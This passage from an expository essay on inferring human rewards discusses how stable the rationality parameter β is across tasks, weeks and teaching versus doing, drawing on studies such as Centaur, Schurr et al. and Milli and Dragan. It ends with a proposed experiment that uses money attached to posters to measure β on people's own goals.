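Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that some of the apparent changes in level may instead be changes in noise. Either way, a planning depth estimated on one task and then held fixed is a poor guide to a task that looks different.

### Models trained on many experiments

Researchers can train a model on many tasks so that it learns how behavior depends on the task, instead of choosing a few features by hand. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built their model, Centaur, by further training an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than specialized cognitive models did. It also predicted behavior better than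 the original language model when the researchers changed a task's cover story, changed its structure or used a kind of task absent from the training data.

Centaur has no β to freeze, but a system could use the whole model as a frozen planner. It could describe the target task to Centaur once for each candidate reward function, with the points stated in the instructions, and see which description makes the person's actual choices most probable. This would work only if Centaur's predictions followed the instructions. Critics tested this by replacing the instructions of some tasks with an order to always give the same answer, and Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions. A model that has learned what people usually do in an experiment, regardless of the goal they were given, has not separated errors from goals. Critics have also found that Centaur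 behaves differently from people when it generates a whole sequence of choices instead of predicting the next choice from a real person's previous ones.

A less flexible model may transfer more safely. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) builds a behavioral theory of choice into a machine-learning model called BEAST-GB. In experimental settings outside its training data, the model predicted choices better than carrying over people's observed behavior from another setting did. That is encouraging for calibrated functions, since a frozen β also carries observed behavior from one setting to another, but predicting average choices is easier than recovering what one person wants.

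### The same person weeks later

A person may change even if the task stays the same. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people perform seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of a parameter's variation that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means nobody's parameter changed from week to week.

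β had a stability of 0.90 for choices between lottery tickets and 0.91 for choices between money now and more money later. The parameters for people's tastes in these tasks, risk attitude and impatience, were at least as stable. But in a task where people learned which of two slot machines paid more, the weight on the difference in value, which plays the role of β, had a stability of only 0.49. In a task that required pressing a key for some pictures and not for others, the rate of random responses had a stability of 0.45.

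Suppose, for illustration, that people's β typically differs from the average by a factor of 1.8. With a stability of 0.90, one person's β would typically differ by a factor of about 1.3 between two weeks. With a stability of 0.49, it would differ by a factor of about 1.8, so freezing one week's measurement would be no more accurate than using the average person's β.

The higher figures also depend on having many sessions. Schurr and colleagues fitted all 12 weeks together, which steadies each week's estimate by drawing on the same person's other weeks. When they treated every session as if it came from a different person, stability fell for every parameter, mostly to below 0.5. An experimenter with one calibration session is closer to the second case. Schurr and colleagues report that earlier studies, which rarely had more than two sessions, also mostly found poor stability. The figure for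 lottery tickets also excludes people who almost always took the safe ticket.

Some of the change came from practice, which raised β in both the lottery task and the task about waiting for money, and affected almost every other parameter. The effect was largest in the early weeks. An experimenter could therefore let people practice before measuring them, or fit a curve to β and extrapolate. Mood also had an effect, but it differed between tasks. On days when people felt better, their choices about waiting for money were noisier, but they made fewer random responses in the key-pressing task.

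### Showing a task instead of doing it

People may also behave differently depending on why they are performing a task, even when the task, day and reward are the same. In most calibration tasks, people are trying to earn points, whereas someone demonstrating a task to a robot may be trying to teach the robot.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it for someone else. Participants moved around a grid toward a goal, over white tiles and tiles in three other colors. White was always safe, and each of the other colors was either safe or cost two points. Everyone knew which colors were safe. Half of the participants only earned their own points. The other half also earned whatever a partner would score on a different grid after watching them.

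People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered across several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes went back over the same tiles. Ho and colleagues found that a model of a teacher who picks routes to make the reward clear described these demonstrations better than an ordinary planner did, even when the planner's noise level was fitted to them. An observer who expects efficient routes would see much of this behavior as noise.

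A β measured while people earn points would therefore misdescribe their demonstrations, and so would a β fitted to the demonstrations. A robot that treated every detour as a preference might also conclude that the person likes orange tiles, when they only meant to show that orange tiles are harmless. But in practice, the extra information in demonstrations seems to outweigh the distortion. Ho and colleagues found that a standard inference method, which assumes that people are only doing the task, learned the rewards better when people were demonstrating the task than when they were just doing it.

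Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what a robot should assume when it doesn't know whether a person is just doing a task or also trying to teach. Suppose a robot sees someone walk along a pavement beside some grass, and thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. Someone who is just walking takes the pavement half the time if grass is allowed, so the robot should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A teacher who wanted to show that grass is allowed would always walk on it. If the robot assumes it is watching a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and may well be wrong.

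Write U(person, robot) for how well the pair does, where each either does or assumes "teach" or "literal". Milli and Dragan prove that

U(teach, teach) ≥ U(teach, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teach).

The first inequality in the proof holds because the best possible match for a teacher is the robot that assumes teaching. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best possible match for a literal person.

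Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is safer. The theorem supports this for the worst case, since the robot gets its lowest payoff when it assumes teaching and the person is literal. But the theorem doesn't show which mistake loses more. If the payoffs with a teaching person were 90 for assuming teaching and 60 for assuming literalness, and those with a literal person were 50 and 55, assuming teaching would gain 30 points in the first case and lose 5 in the second, so it would usually be the better choice.

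Milli and Dragan's stronger evidence is empirical and uses demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Even when people were teaching, the literal robot identified the reward function slightly more often than the robot that assumed they were teaching, although the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach. Yet estimating how much each person was teaching didn't change the robot's accuracy, and they show that a model that predicts people better can infer their rewards worse. A teaching parameter therefore needs to be tested on hidden rewards, just as a model of a bias does.

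The experimenter can at least give the calibration task the same purpose as the target task. If users will be teaching a robot, calibration participants should know that a robot will learn from them, and their pay should depend partly on what it earns afterwards. Ho and colleagues paid participants this way, but with a human partner in place of the robot.

### From assigned goals to one's own

Nearly all of these studies assign the goal in both of the tasks they compare, whereas reward inference requires carrying parameters from a task with a known goal to one with an unknown goal. Oprea's comparison of lotteries with riskless mirrors comes closer to this, because only the mirrors have a right answer, but the dispute over what participants understood makes the comparison hard to interpret.

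β could plausibly move in either direction. A list of points tells people exactly what each option is worth, whereas people choosing for themselves have to work out what they want, which could make them less consistent. They may also care more about the result and take more trouble over it.

Measuring β on someone's own goals seems impossible at first, because their choices reveal only the product of β and an unknown difference in reward. But an experimenter can control part of the reward by adding money. Suppose a participant chooses between two posters to take home, and poster A comes with m cents. If v is the value of a poster to the participant in cents, then

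log odds of choosing A = β × (v_A − v_B + m).

The experimenter varies m, sometimes making it negative by attaching the money to B instead. β is the rate at which the log odds rise with m, and the value of m at which the participant picks each poster equally often gives the difference between the posters. Neither estimate requires knowing v in advance.

The same participant would also make these choices with tokens instead of posters, and the experimenter would buy back each type of token at a stated price. The screen, the time limit and the range of m would be the same, and half the participants would start with the tokens. One randomly picked choice from each part would count for real. If β per cent were the same for tokens and posters, a value measured on assigned goals would have carried over to the participant's own goals.

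Suppose a participant's β doesn't carry over from tokens to posters. With no money attached, they pick poster A over poster B 73% of the time, so the log odds are about 1. They pick the posters equally often when B comes with 20 cents, so they value A at 20 cents more, and their β for posters is 0.05 for each cent of difference in value. If their β for tokens was 0.10, a system that used that value for posters would infer a difference of only 10 cents.

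With about 200 well-chosen choices in each part, the experimenter could estimate one person's ratio of the two β values to within about 35 to 40%, which is too rough to correct that person's β. With 50 participants, the experimenter could estimate the average ratio to within about 5%, not counting real differences between people. If the ratio were much the same for everyone, a researcher could multiply any calibrated β by the average. If it varied widely, a β calibrated on assigned goals would need a large margin of error, however precisely it was measured.

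A lower β for posters could reflect preferences that change from day to day rather than more mistakes about people's own goals. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could show participants some of their choices again a minute later and let them change any they consider mistakes. If participants kept choices that contradicted one another, their preferences were probably changing.

The same method could extend to demonstrations, with colored tiles standing for different posters and for small sums of money. It doesn't work for goals that people won't trade for money. A nurse deciding which patient to see first would presumably not be swayed by 20 cents, so the log odds of the nurse's choice would not change with the amount offered, and the method would estimate β as zero even if the nurse chose very carefully.
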